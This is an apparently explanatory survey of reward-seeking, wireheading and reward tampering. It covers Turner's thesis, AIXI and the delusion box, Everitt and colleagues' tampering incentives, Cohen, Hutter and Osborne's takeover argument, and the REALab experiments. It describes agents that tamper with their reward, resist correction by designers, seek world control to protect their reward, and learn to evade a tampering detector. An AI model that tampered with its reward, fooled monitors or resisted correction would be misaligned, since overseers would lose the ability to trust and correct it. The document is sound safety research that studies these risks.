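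Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behavior depend on what it believes the grader rewards. Their "grader" can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test, or a monitor that watches the deployed model. A model with fixed weights can therefore be a reward-seeker even though it receives no reward. They also treat reward-seeking as relative to a set of inputs. A model might follow simple habits of pleasing people in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders when a coding task resembles its training.

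The boat-racing agent that circled through a few targets and never finished its lap meets Turner's definition, because it scored well and chose more points over completing the race. It had no beliefs about graders, so it fails the definition from Højmark and colleagues, who name it as an example of what they exclude. They concede that the boundary isn't sharp, because models can be more or less aware of their situation.

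Whether the boat is a reward optimizer also depends on which situations "reliably" covers. The boat made the same choice again and again on its usual course. If the programmers moved the targets, it might keep circling the old spot, as the button-presser kept pressing left. It would then be a reward optimizer only on the course where it learned.

An agent can also fit the definition by beliefs but not the one by choices. A coding model might use double quotation marks because it believes its grader likes them, but always finish the programs that users ask for, even when it knows the grader won't credit them. Its beliefs about the grader guide some of its behavior, so it is a reward-seeker to some degree, but it prefers the task to the reward when the two conflict. Another model might sacrifice every task to please a grader that it badly misunderstands. It would be a thorough reward-seeker,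 but it would not meet the first clause of Turner's definition because it would not get much reward.

Thinking about the grader isn't enough to meet either definition. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from "metagaming", which is reasoning about oversight from outside the story that a task presents. A model may reason this way and then ignore the grader's preferences or act against them. A transcript in which a model discusses its grader is therefore evidence that the model represents the grader. To show that this representation guides the model's actions, we need to find out whether it would have acted differently with different beliefs about the grader.

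### Terminal and instrumental reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues call a reward-seeker terminal if it treats reward or a grader's approval as an end in itself. An instrumental reward-seeker pursues approval to protect some other objective, perhaps by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Their definition of a reward-seeker deliberately covers both, since both do what they believe the grader rewards for as long as there is oversight.

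Instrumental and terminal reward-seekers should behave differently once the grader loses its power. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy a grader that can no longer affect its goals, but a terminal one still does. If no grader exists at all, it is unclear what a terminal reward-seeker would count as success. An observer who sees a model only under effective supervision would therefore struggle to tell which kind it is.

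Turner's definition doesn't separate the two either. A model that sacrificed a task to get reward because it feared retraining would count as a reward optimizer. But the essay's thesis, that trained agents will not come to "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal", is only about the strongest kind of terminal wanting. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward. An agent can therefore meet the essay's definition of a reward optimizer without contradicting its thesis. Anyone who offers an experiment as a refutation or confirmation of the essay has to say whether it bears on the definition or the thesis.

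A terminal desire for reward also has a scope. An agent that wants only the current episode's reward has no reason to follow a plan that increases reward only in later episodes, whereas an agent that wants reward in general might accept a low score now to gain control over future scores. The line between terminal and instrumental desires may also be blurred in practice, as it is in people, who can start out wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting it for its own sake. AIXI, an idealized planner, plans for reward by definition, but researchers have to investigate whether a trained network does.

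### What "reward is enough" asserts

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesize in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is a squirrel that acts to maximize how much food it eats. They infer that reward is enough to drive behavior that exhibits abilities such as knowledge, learning and perception, and that agents that learn by trial and error to maximize reward could acquire most or all of these abilities.

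"Reward is enough" is mainly a claim about a training objective. An ability subserves the maximization of reward if it helps the agent get reward, much as good eyesight helps an animal leave offspring even if the animal never thinks about offspring. Suppose researchers trained a kitchen robot with a reward for cleanliness, and it became perceptive, knowledgeable and good at dealing with people. That would support the hypothesis even if the robot cared only about clean surfaces and had no concept of reward. If powerful algorithms in rich environments failed to produce such abilities, that would count against the hypothesis, whatever goals the trained policy had.

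The wording does allow another reading, because the full hypothesis refers to the maximization of reward "by an agent acting in its environment". The agent is therefore the grammatical maximizer, and "learn to maximize reward" can describe either the agent's aim or the standard by which an algorithm improves the agent. At least one set of critics took the hypothesis as a claim about what to train on. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects that a single number may not adequately handle several conflicting objectives. It adds that even if maximizing one number did lead to artificial general intelligence, the result would be much more likely to do harm.

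Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish this hypothesis from Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which is about what reward functions can express. One could accept both the older hypothesis and the claim that training on reward can produce every ability associated with intelligence, and still deny that the trained agent wants reward.

Turner at first read *Reward is enough* as denying that distinction. In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, he called the paper's thesis plainly wrong. He had searched for 15 minutes without finding a reinforcement learning researcher who objected to it on his grounds, and he took this as a sign that the field had missed the point. The commenter who separates the algorithm's target from the policy's replied by quoting the paper's summary and argued that reward can be enough to drive intelligent-seeming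 behavior whether or not the learned policy optimizes it. Biologists are likewise right to say that evolution optimizes genetic fitness, even though people don't aim at it.

Turner went back to the paper, concluded that he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment. He still disagreed with some of the paper and thought that Sutton and his coauthors did not understand the main points of his essay. The commenter seems to be right about the published hypothesis, because the summary makes no prediction about what a trained policy values. We can't tell from the hypothesis whether its authors privately expect trained agents to want reward.

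### Three claims rewritten

A claim about reward maximization becomes much easier to check once it names a quantity, a maximizer and a manner.

**"Reinforcement learning agents maximize reward."** If this sentence is about training, it can be rewritten as "The policy-gradient algorithm shifts the policy, on average, toward actions that bring more delivered reward." The mathematics of the update supports this claim for small enough steps. If the sentence is about the trained policy, a better version is "The policy obtains a high training return on tasks like those in training." This is a prediction about scores, and it can be false of a particular model even if the claim about the algorithm is true.

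The claim "The model hard-coded the test answers because it wants reward" goes beyond the observation, which supports only the claim that the policy obtained a high training return by copying the answers the tests expect. A habit learned in training, a terminal desire for reward, or an instrumental one could each produce the same program. To support the causal claim, the speaker needs evidence that the model would have written something else if it had believed that the grader rewarded something else. Even that evidence would not settle whether the model wants reward for its own sake.

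The claim **"A smart enough agent will seize control of its reward"** assumes that a smart enough agent will want delivered reward for its own sake, but intelligence alone doesn't supply that desire. One version makes the desire a condition: "A policy that wants delivered reward for its own sake will alter the score before it reaches the update, if it expects to gain more this way than any other." This version is close to true by definition.

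## Check wireheading arguments about agents built to plan for reward

Some agents are built to maximize reward: their designer defines them by an equation that picks, at each step, the action with the highest expected reward. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Most of the older arguments about wireheading concern such agents, and several include proofs.

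### How AIXI chooses

AIXI acts, receives an observation that includes a reward, and acts again. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far in response to its actions. A program n bits long gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which favors simple explanations. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted average of total future reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm, since no computer can carry out the calculation exactly.

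Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Ordinary work earns a reward of 0.5 per step under both programs. AIXI can also pull a lever it has never pulled before. Pulling it earns nothing under the shorter program and sets the reward to 1 under the longer one.

With one step left, pulling the lever has an expected reward of 0.2 and working has 0.5, so AIXI works. With five steps left, it pulls the lever to find out what the lever does. Pulling lowers the expected reward on the first step but has a 20% chance of revealing a way to earn 1 on every remaining step, so the expected total is 2.6, compared with 2.5 for working. AIXI chooses actions by the reward it predicts, so it can pull a lever without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

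The equation also doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter ranks one policy as at least as intelligent as another if it yields higher expected reward in every circumstance. A policy that forges its reward can therefore rank very high.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalizes the lever to a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. With every action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box applies to the environment's observation. At first the program leaves observations unchanged.

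They compare four agents that all plan as AIXI does. The agents differ mainly in their *utility function*, which assigns a number to a history of actions and observations.

- The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation. It programs the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
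- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It has the box output something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as its observations rule out more possible environments. It does not keep using the box, because the box would hide the complicated world that it could be learning about.

An agent has to believe in the box before it will use it. Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn a perfect 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

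P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches by the time P passes 67%, and one that earns 0.9 may not switch until P passes 91%. An agent that already earns 1 gains nothing by switching. The goal-seeking agent may switch at a much lower P, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If honest work takes ten steps and a faked success takes three, a P of 1/128 is enough.

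Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs. Within that setting, the reasoning seems right. The knowledge-seeking agent is a useful check on it, since its utility also depends only on its history. The problem therefore arises when an agent can manufacture inputs that score well, not simply because it cares about its inputs, and an agent can manufacture a reward of 1 much more easily than a discovery.

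An agent that already uses the box can still lose its reward if its code is overwritten. Ring and Orseau add environments that can do this, and consider a special case in which the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to zero. In that case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. It also stays well informed because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves.

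### Judging the future by the present utility function

One reply keeps the planning but changes the quantity the agent plans for. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. A rewrite that makes every outcome score 1 would rate highly under the new function, but it usually rates poorly under the current one because the machine would stop pursuing what the current one values.

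*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this protection holds. In its example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a utility of 1 per step totals 10. Good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, and careless play earns 0.1 per step, or 1 in total.

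A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it values the rewrite at 10 and makes it. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its present utility function and foresees that it would no longer try to play well after the rewrite, so it values the rewrite at 1 and doesn't make it. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function but doesn't foresee any change in its play. It values the rewrite at 5, the same as leaving its code alone, so it might make the change by accident.

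Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of all three results. They show that if the realistic agent knows what its modifications will do, every optimal policy makes only harmless ones. The drawback is that the same foresight leads a realistic agent with a badly chosen utility function to resist its designers' attempts to replace it.

Dewey (2011) argues in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not what people want. He proposes "value learners" instead. A value learner has a pool of possible utility functions and a fixed rule for what counts as evidence for each, so it can treat reward as evidence about what is valuable rather than as the valuable thing itself.

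An agent can also forge evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows this with another chess agent, which gives probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will treat the report as proof that losing is worth +1. It therefore expects a value of 1 from this plan and prefers it to the neutral position.

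Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match the rewards implied by its current beliefs about value. Rigging a sensor so that it is certain to report 1 fails that test. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent no longer loses on purpose. They prove this only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave open how best to build the matching beliefs the agent needs.

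### Utility over a model of the world

An agent that protects its utility function may still tamper with the function's inputs. The realistic chess agent won't replace its utility function, but it might alter the chess program so that the program reports wins, and Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore has the agent infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. A delusion that cut him off from their real condition would not help them.

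In one of his two worked examples, the environment contains a hidden switch that holds its position for four steps, then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it has guessed the next position correctly. It normally sees the switch, but it can overwrite what it sees. If it watches the switch, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its view, it can only guess at random and the average falls to 0.5, so it keeps watching.

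If utility depended on the *displayed* position instead, the agent could set the display to match each guess and score 1 every time. This would change only the quantity the agent maximizes, not the world, the available actions or the planning.

Everitt and Hutter write the difference as two formulas, where P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s:

reward agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r

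utility agent: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s)

The received reward r appears only in the reward agent's formula. But the state s includes the condition of the agent's sensors, so a designer can choose a u that assigns high utility to states where a sensor is stuck at 1. Everitt and Hutter construct such a function, and the agent that has it wireheads. Utility over states removes the incentive to wirehead only if u doesn't depend on whether the sensor is stuck.

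Hibbard acknowledges other limits. He demonstrates the idea by example and has no general proof. The designer has to describe what matters, perhaps as "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model or match the wrong thing. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it loses its reason to keep its observations accurate. In a short later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard concedes that the agent needs an accurate model but thinks an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

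### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several of these designs in one small world in their 2021 paper on reward tampering. An agent moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are Θ_diamond = +1 and Θ_rock = −1. The installed function starts with both signs reversed. Each parameter has a tile that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. Another tile represents the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values whenever the agent passes.

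A standard agent, which plans for the reward it will observe, sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended function gives 1 − 2 = −1.

The paper uses the term *current-reward-function optimization* for Schmidhuber's idea that an agent judges all future states by its current reward function. That function may change later, so the agent may work against its own earlier efforts, for example by hauling rocks in and then hauling them out again. The paper calls this time-inconsistency (TI) and describes two ways an agent can treat it. A TI-considering agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would follow its current function forever, then adopts whatever function is installed at the next step.

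In another design, *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user provides as evidence about that reward. It has no installed reward function to protect. The table gives the reward per step once each agent has brought in everything it thinks is worth having.

| Design | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
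| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone, collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles to change them | 1 if it happens to pass the user, otherwise 2 | 1 if it happens to pass the user, otherwise −2 |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

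The TI-considering agent never changes its reward function, but it does worse than the standard agent by the user's measure because it starts with a wrong objective and keeps it. By the paper's definition it also tampers, because the user was counting on the agent not to walk around the correction. It has the same foresight as the realistic chess agent, while the TI-ignoring agent resembles the ignorant one. Ignorance looked like a defect in the chess example because the agent might damage itself, but here it allows the user to correct a mistake. Which is better depends on whether accidents or uncorrected errors are the greater worry.

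Another design uses the reward function that *would have existed* if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond whatever the tiles show.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment in an earlier version of this grid, where the reward correctly favored diamonds at the start but the agent could redirect it to rocks by pushing a word. A standard agent quickly learned to redirect it. That agent collected more reward than one with current-reward-function optimization, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. To build the safer agent, they trained one network to value rocks and another to value diamonds, and used the current reward description to select between them.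 The design therefore needs access to the reward function itself, not just the numbers it produces.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The paper's results for current-reward-function optimization rest on four assumptions.

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
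- Reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed at the time. A function that paid a point whenever the *later* function gave a high score would recommend tampering even by today's standard.
- The reward function gives no information about how the world works. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may have a reason to provoke one.
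- Some working reward function always exists. A crash that left the agent with none would fall outside the analysis.

If the first three hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function as long as privacy and state-dependence hold. That agent may still cause trouble by getting into a position from which it cannot achieve the user's next objective.

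Direct learning needs similar assumptions about the user's data, and it also depends on the designer to specify how that data relates to the intended reward. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this relation from experience. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with a good specification, an agent seeking better information might forcefully interrogate the user. The agent that imagines a harmless policy may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

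The proofs use diagrams of cause and effect, in which an agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee a reason, so the paper claims only that a standard agent "may" have a reason to tamper. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward everywhere would have no reason to tamper.

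### Tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs

All these agents could see the whole grid. In another version, the agent and its reward function both get their input from a camera that shows only four tiles, and the reward is the number of diamonds that the camera shows in the goal area. The agent can tape a small picture of a diamond over part of the lens by visiting a certain tile. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with pictures of diamonds and walking to the goal area.

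The 2021 paper calls this *input tampering*, as opposed to *reward function tampering*, which changes the reward function's code, its output or the feedback that trains it. The camera shows O(Sₜ; Θᴼ), where Θᴼ describes how the state of the world turns into an image. Input tampering changes Θᴼ, while reward function tampering changes the Θ in the reward formula.

Planning with the current reward function does not remove the agent's incentive to fake the camera's picture, because the current function would still give full reward for a picture faked later. This kind of tampering is also harder for an engineer to test for. The reward function is a program that anyone can run on any input, whereas the relation between the world and the picture involves the world itself and can't be queried so easily. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, faking the picture at least deprives the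 agent of information it may need, but with separate cameras the agent loses nothing.

One solution, from Hibbard, is a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures then gains nothing from them. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Alternatively, the reward function can depend on the whole history and give no reward after a visit to the tile. For any task that a fixed sequence of choices can reliably complete, some history-based function rewards only that sequence. But a designer who could write such a function could usually program the behavior directly.

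The kind of tampering the delusion box involves depends on the agent. The goal-seeking agent uses it to falsify the input to its utility function, which is input tampering. The reinforcement-learning agent uses it to overwrite the reward itself, which counts as tampering with the reward function's output under the 2021 definitions.

### What has to be added for a trained policy

None of these arguments shows that training produces the kind of agent they describe. Everitt and colleagues define an "RL agent" in a footnote as any agent that optimizes a reward signal, so their claims about RL agents assume this optimization. They also say they focus "solely on outer alignment", which concerns whether the training objective is the right one. Whether the trained network adopts that objective is a separate question, called inner alignment.

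Applying a wireheading argument to a trained policy therefore requires the premise that the policy picks the action it predicts will score highest on some quantity, and that tampering would raise that quantity. High scores in training do not establish this, because a policy can earn them by habit. Turner's thesis that trained agents won't primarily value reward amounts to denying the premise, so AIXI's behavior is not evidence against it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in the other direction, from explicit assumptions about how an advanced agent forms and tests its beliefs about reward.

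A system that plans with predicted reward may still not satisfy the whole premise. If nobody tampered during training, its reward predictor may have learned either to predict the number in the register or to count diamonds in the goal area. The planner maximizes predicted reward in both cases, but it would tamper only in the first.

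## Check what happens when an agent is trained on a reward it can alter

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice that its past rewards fit more than one explanation of where reward comes from, run an experiment to decide between them, and then tamper with its reward. The argument is about an idealized agent. Researchers at DeepMind have trained small neural networks on rewards that the networks could alter. Their standard agents tampered in most episodes, with no sign that they had reasoned about reward.

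### The box and the camera

Cohen and his coauthors imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. They assume the number on the box is correct, which removes the usual worry that designers chose the wrong objective.

The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses it could form:

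- The distal model: reward equals the number on the box.
- The proximal model: reward equals the number the camera sees.

If the box has displayed 0.61, 0.58 and 0.64 and nothing has blocked the camera, both models predict those numbers as the rewards. They disagree only when the camera records something other than the box's display. The agent can cause this by holding up a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it while the box displays 0.6. The reward is then 0.9, but the distal model predicts 0.6, so the distal model is false.

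The experiment can have only one result, because the reward does arrive through the camera. Cohen and colleagues claim more generally that when people send a reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper a few times during training, to teach the agent that the camera's number is not the real reward. Cohen replied that people would need some way to mark those rewards as wrong, such as a button. The agent could then add an exception to the proximal model for when someone has pressed the button, and the adjusted model would fit the new data too. But each correction makes the proximal model a little more complicated, and enough of them might lead an agent to dismiss it. Cohen would like someone to test this.

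An agent that adopts the distal model pursues the intended objective, since the box is always right. One that adopts the proximal model pursues delivered reward, which it can raise by tampering with the camera's input.

### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen breaks the argument into six assumptions:

1. Above some level of ability, an agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
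2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias toward the distal model.
4. Testing costs little.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions has some way to gain lasting control of its reward, which Cohen thinks would mean taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it can win.

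The last two assumptions make a curious agent dangerous. If the agent taped a "1" over the camera lens today, its reward would rise, but people would take the paper down and probably switch the agent off. Cohen therefore expects an agent with long-term aims to avoid conspicuous tampering until it can keep control. Even then, it would prefer a 99.99999% chance of permanent maximum reward to a 99.9999% chance. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, concludes that the agent would compete with people for all usable energy, because more energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and humans.

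Cohen gives cases in which the assumptions fail. For a chess program, the distal model is that winning earns reward. The proximal model has to include a planet with a computer on it that simulates the game. This model is so much more complicated that a rational agent wouldn't use a move to test it. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may also decide that a test isn't worthwhile.

These two exceptions are connected, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and a test uses up one step. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then give itself 1 per step without anyone stopping it. Let q be the probability it assigns to the proximal model and N the number of steps it cares about. Honest work earns 0.6·N, while testing first earns (N − 1)(0.6 + 0.4·q). Testing is better if

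q > 1.5/(N − 1)

An agent that looks five steps ahead tests only if q is above 37.5%. One that looks 1,001 steps ahead tests if q is above 0.15%. If q is one in a billion, the agent must look more than 1.5 billion steps ahead before it tests. A designer can therefore prevent the test with a short horizon or a strong bias toward the distal model, but a weak bias doesn't prevent it if the horizon is very long.

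Cohen points out that a short horizon can fail, because an agent that maximizes reward over the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour. He also describes sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens. If the room is secure, this would undermine the assumption that the agent has some way to take over.

### Does the agent plan by hypotheses about reward?

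For trained networks, the most questionable parts of the argument are the first assumption and what the paper builds into its idealized agent. That agent has to model where its reward comes from and choose actions *because* the model predicts they will bring reward. A policy-gradient network need not observe its reward at all, so it may do neither.

Cohen defends the assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. Fixed habits won't work well, because what scores in one game may be useless in the next. The agent has to watch something, such as the score on the screen, and treat it as evidence about what to aim for. That signal is physical, so the agent could interfere with it. Even a chatbot convinced that its only goal was to hear "perfect, that's great" could try to control what its microphone picks up.

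This is a good argument that very capable agents must work out what to do as they go, but a weaker one that they will want the reward signal. An assistant could treat a user's thanks as evidence that it understood the request, without having any interest in forging the thanks. Dewey's value learners use reward as evidence in this way, although the chess example with the rigged sensor showed that such an agent can still forge its evidence.

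Cohen concedes that training could produce a policy that does a narrow task well without reasoning about what it should be doing. Part of the disagreement is also about what "reward maximizer" means. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent, so his use of the term includes some agents that would never alter their reward.

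### A reward made of two blocks

A network can also learn to tamper without any hypothesis about reward. Kumar and colleagues built REALab, the simulated world with movable reward blocks, to let researchers study this. They describe the problem as a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a reinforcement-learning task: it specifies states, actions, how actions change the state, and a reward function. The corrupt-feedback version adds a query that the agent puts to its supervisor, and a function that may distort the answer on the way back:

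true feedback: D = δ(s, k)

observed feedback: D̃ = c(s′, k, D)

Here s is the current state, s′ the state after the agent has acted, k the query, δ the supervisor's feedback function and c the corruption function. Since c depends on s′, the agent's action can affect the feedback it observes. A standard learner's query is always about the action it has just taken, but the model also allows queries about other actions.

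In REALab, all feedback passes through *registers*, which are physical objects. The main type consists of a base block and an offset block, and its reading is the distance between them along one axis. To write a value, the simulator moves only the offset block, placing it that distance from the base block's original position.

Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the true reward is 1 at every step. The simulator puts the offset block at position 1, and the agent reads 1 − 0 = 1. The agent can now interfere in two ways:

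- It pushes the offset block to position 6 and reads 6. At the next step the simulator puts the offset block back at 1, and the error disappears.
- It pushes the base block to position −5. The simulator still puts the offset block at 1, so the agent reads 1 − (−5) = 6. Every later reading is also 5 too high unless something moves the base block again.

Kumar and colleagues intend these as crude models of a person who gives one distorted rating and a person whose preferences have permanently changed.

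### What the agents learned

Uesato and colleagues trained agents in this world and called their work the first empirical study of tampering incentives in neural network policies. In their main task, Unlock Door, a large room contains small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples first.

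The standard agent learned from the reward it read in the register. For comparison, another agent learned from the true reward through a channel it could not affect. Other agents learned from approval ratings, which also went through a register. Because these ratings already take long-term consequences into account, the agents tried to maximize only the next one. The decoupled approval agents differed from the other approval agents only in that each rating was for an action drawn separately from the one they took.

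The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
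| True reward, secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. The returns it trained on were roughly 300 times those of the secure-channel agent, but its true return was about a fifteenth of that agent's. The secure-channel agent had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% rate roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident.

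The detector was a neural network trained to recognize tampering. It penalized suspicious behavior and ended the episode if it put the probability of tampering above 50%. It caught all tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

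The plain approval agents mostly collected apples. They tampered when their route took them next to a register, but they did not go out of their way to reach one, because moving toward a register doesn't get a higher rating until the agent can touch the blocks.

The fairest test of decoupling compares each decoupled agent with the plain approval agent that uses the same algorithm. With decoupling, the tampering rate fell from 26% to 12% for Q-learning and from 18% to 6% for policy gradients. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, though the runs differed by less than 3%. The standard agent's rate varied by 20% across three runs, so its 78% is approximate.

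The approval agents' ratings also came from the network of the agent that had learned from the true reward, an advantage that a real project might lack. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can learn from good ratings sent through a channel it can corrupt, but not how to get good ratings in the first place.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes and the secure-channel agent in 1%, which supports the finding about standard agents. The results don't show a benefit from decoupling, since the plain approval agents also tampered in 1% of episodes. Their rate was probably low because the researchers had trained the source of the ratings to disapprove of tampering.

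### Why a constant cancels

An agent has two actions, working and tampering. Working has a true approval of 1. Tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the number the register shows. The policy works with probability p and has one weight, as in the earlier button example. The direction ∇ log π is 1 − p when the rated action is working and −p when it is tampering. With p = ½, these are +0.5 and −0.5.

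When the agent receives a rating for the action it takes, it works half the time, and each time the update is 1 × 0.5 = +0.5. It tampers the other half, and each time the update is 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average update is −2.25, which moves the agent toward tampering.

Under decoupled approval, the agent draws the rated action and the taken action independently from the same policy, so four combinations are equally likely:

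| Rated action | Taken action | Observed feedback | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tamper | Work | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | −5 |

The average update is now +0.25, toward working, the same as it would be if tampering did not change the register at all: ½ × (1 × 0.5) + ½ × (0 × −0.5) = 0.25.

The general argument takes two lines. Write δ(k) for the true approval of the rated action k and c for the number that the taken action adds to the reading. Because k and c are independent,

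E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)]

The last factor, p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p), is 0 for any p, so the added constant drops out however large it is. Tampering inflates the ratings of both actions equally often, and the average update depends only on how their ratings compare. Single updates can still be large and point the wrong way, as with the −5.

The cancellation depends on tampering adding the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, and they name "self-aggrandizing actions" as an exception. If tampering in the example added 10 only to ratings of tampering, the four updates would be +0.5, +0.5, 0 and −5. Their average is −1, so decoupled approval would train the agent to tamper. A coding agent could do something like this by editing its grader to favor programs that edit the grader.

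The two draws can also become correlated during training. When a Q-learning policy favors tampering, it takes and asks about that action more often, so ratings of tampering tend to coincide with inflated readings. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the policy rarely asks about. They ran a two-action problem like the one above 100 times from random starting points. With the correction, the agent favored the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. It did so in 15% of runs without the correction, and in none with plain approval.

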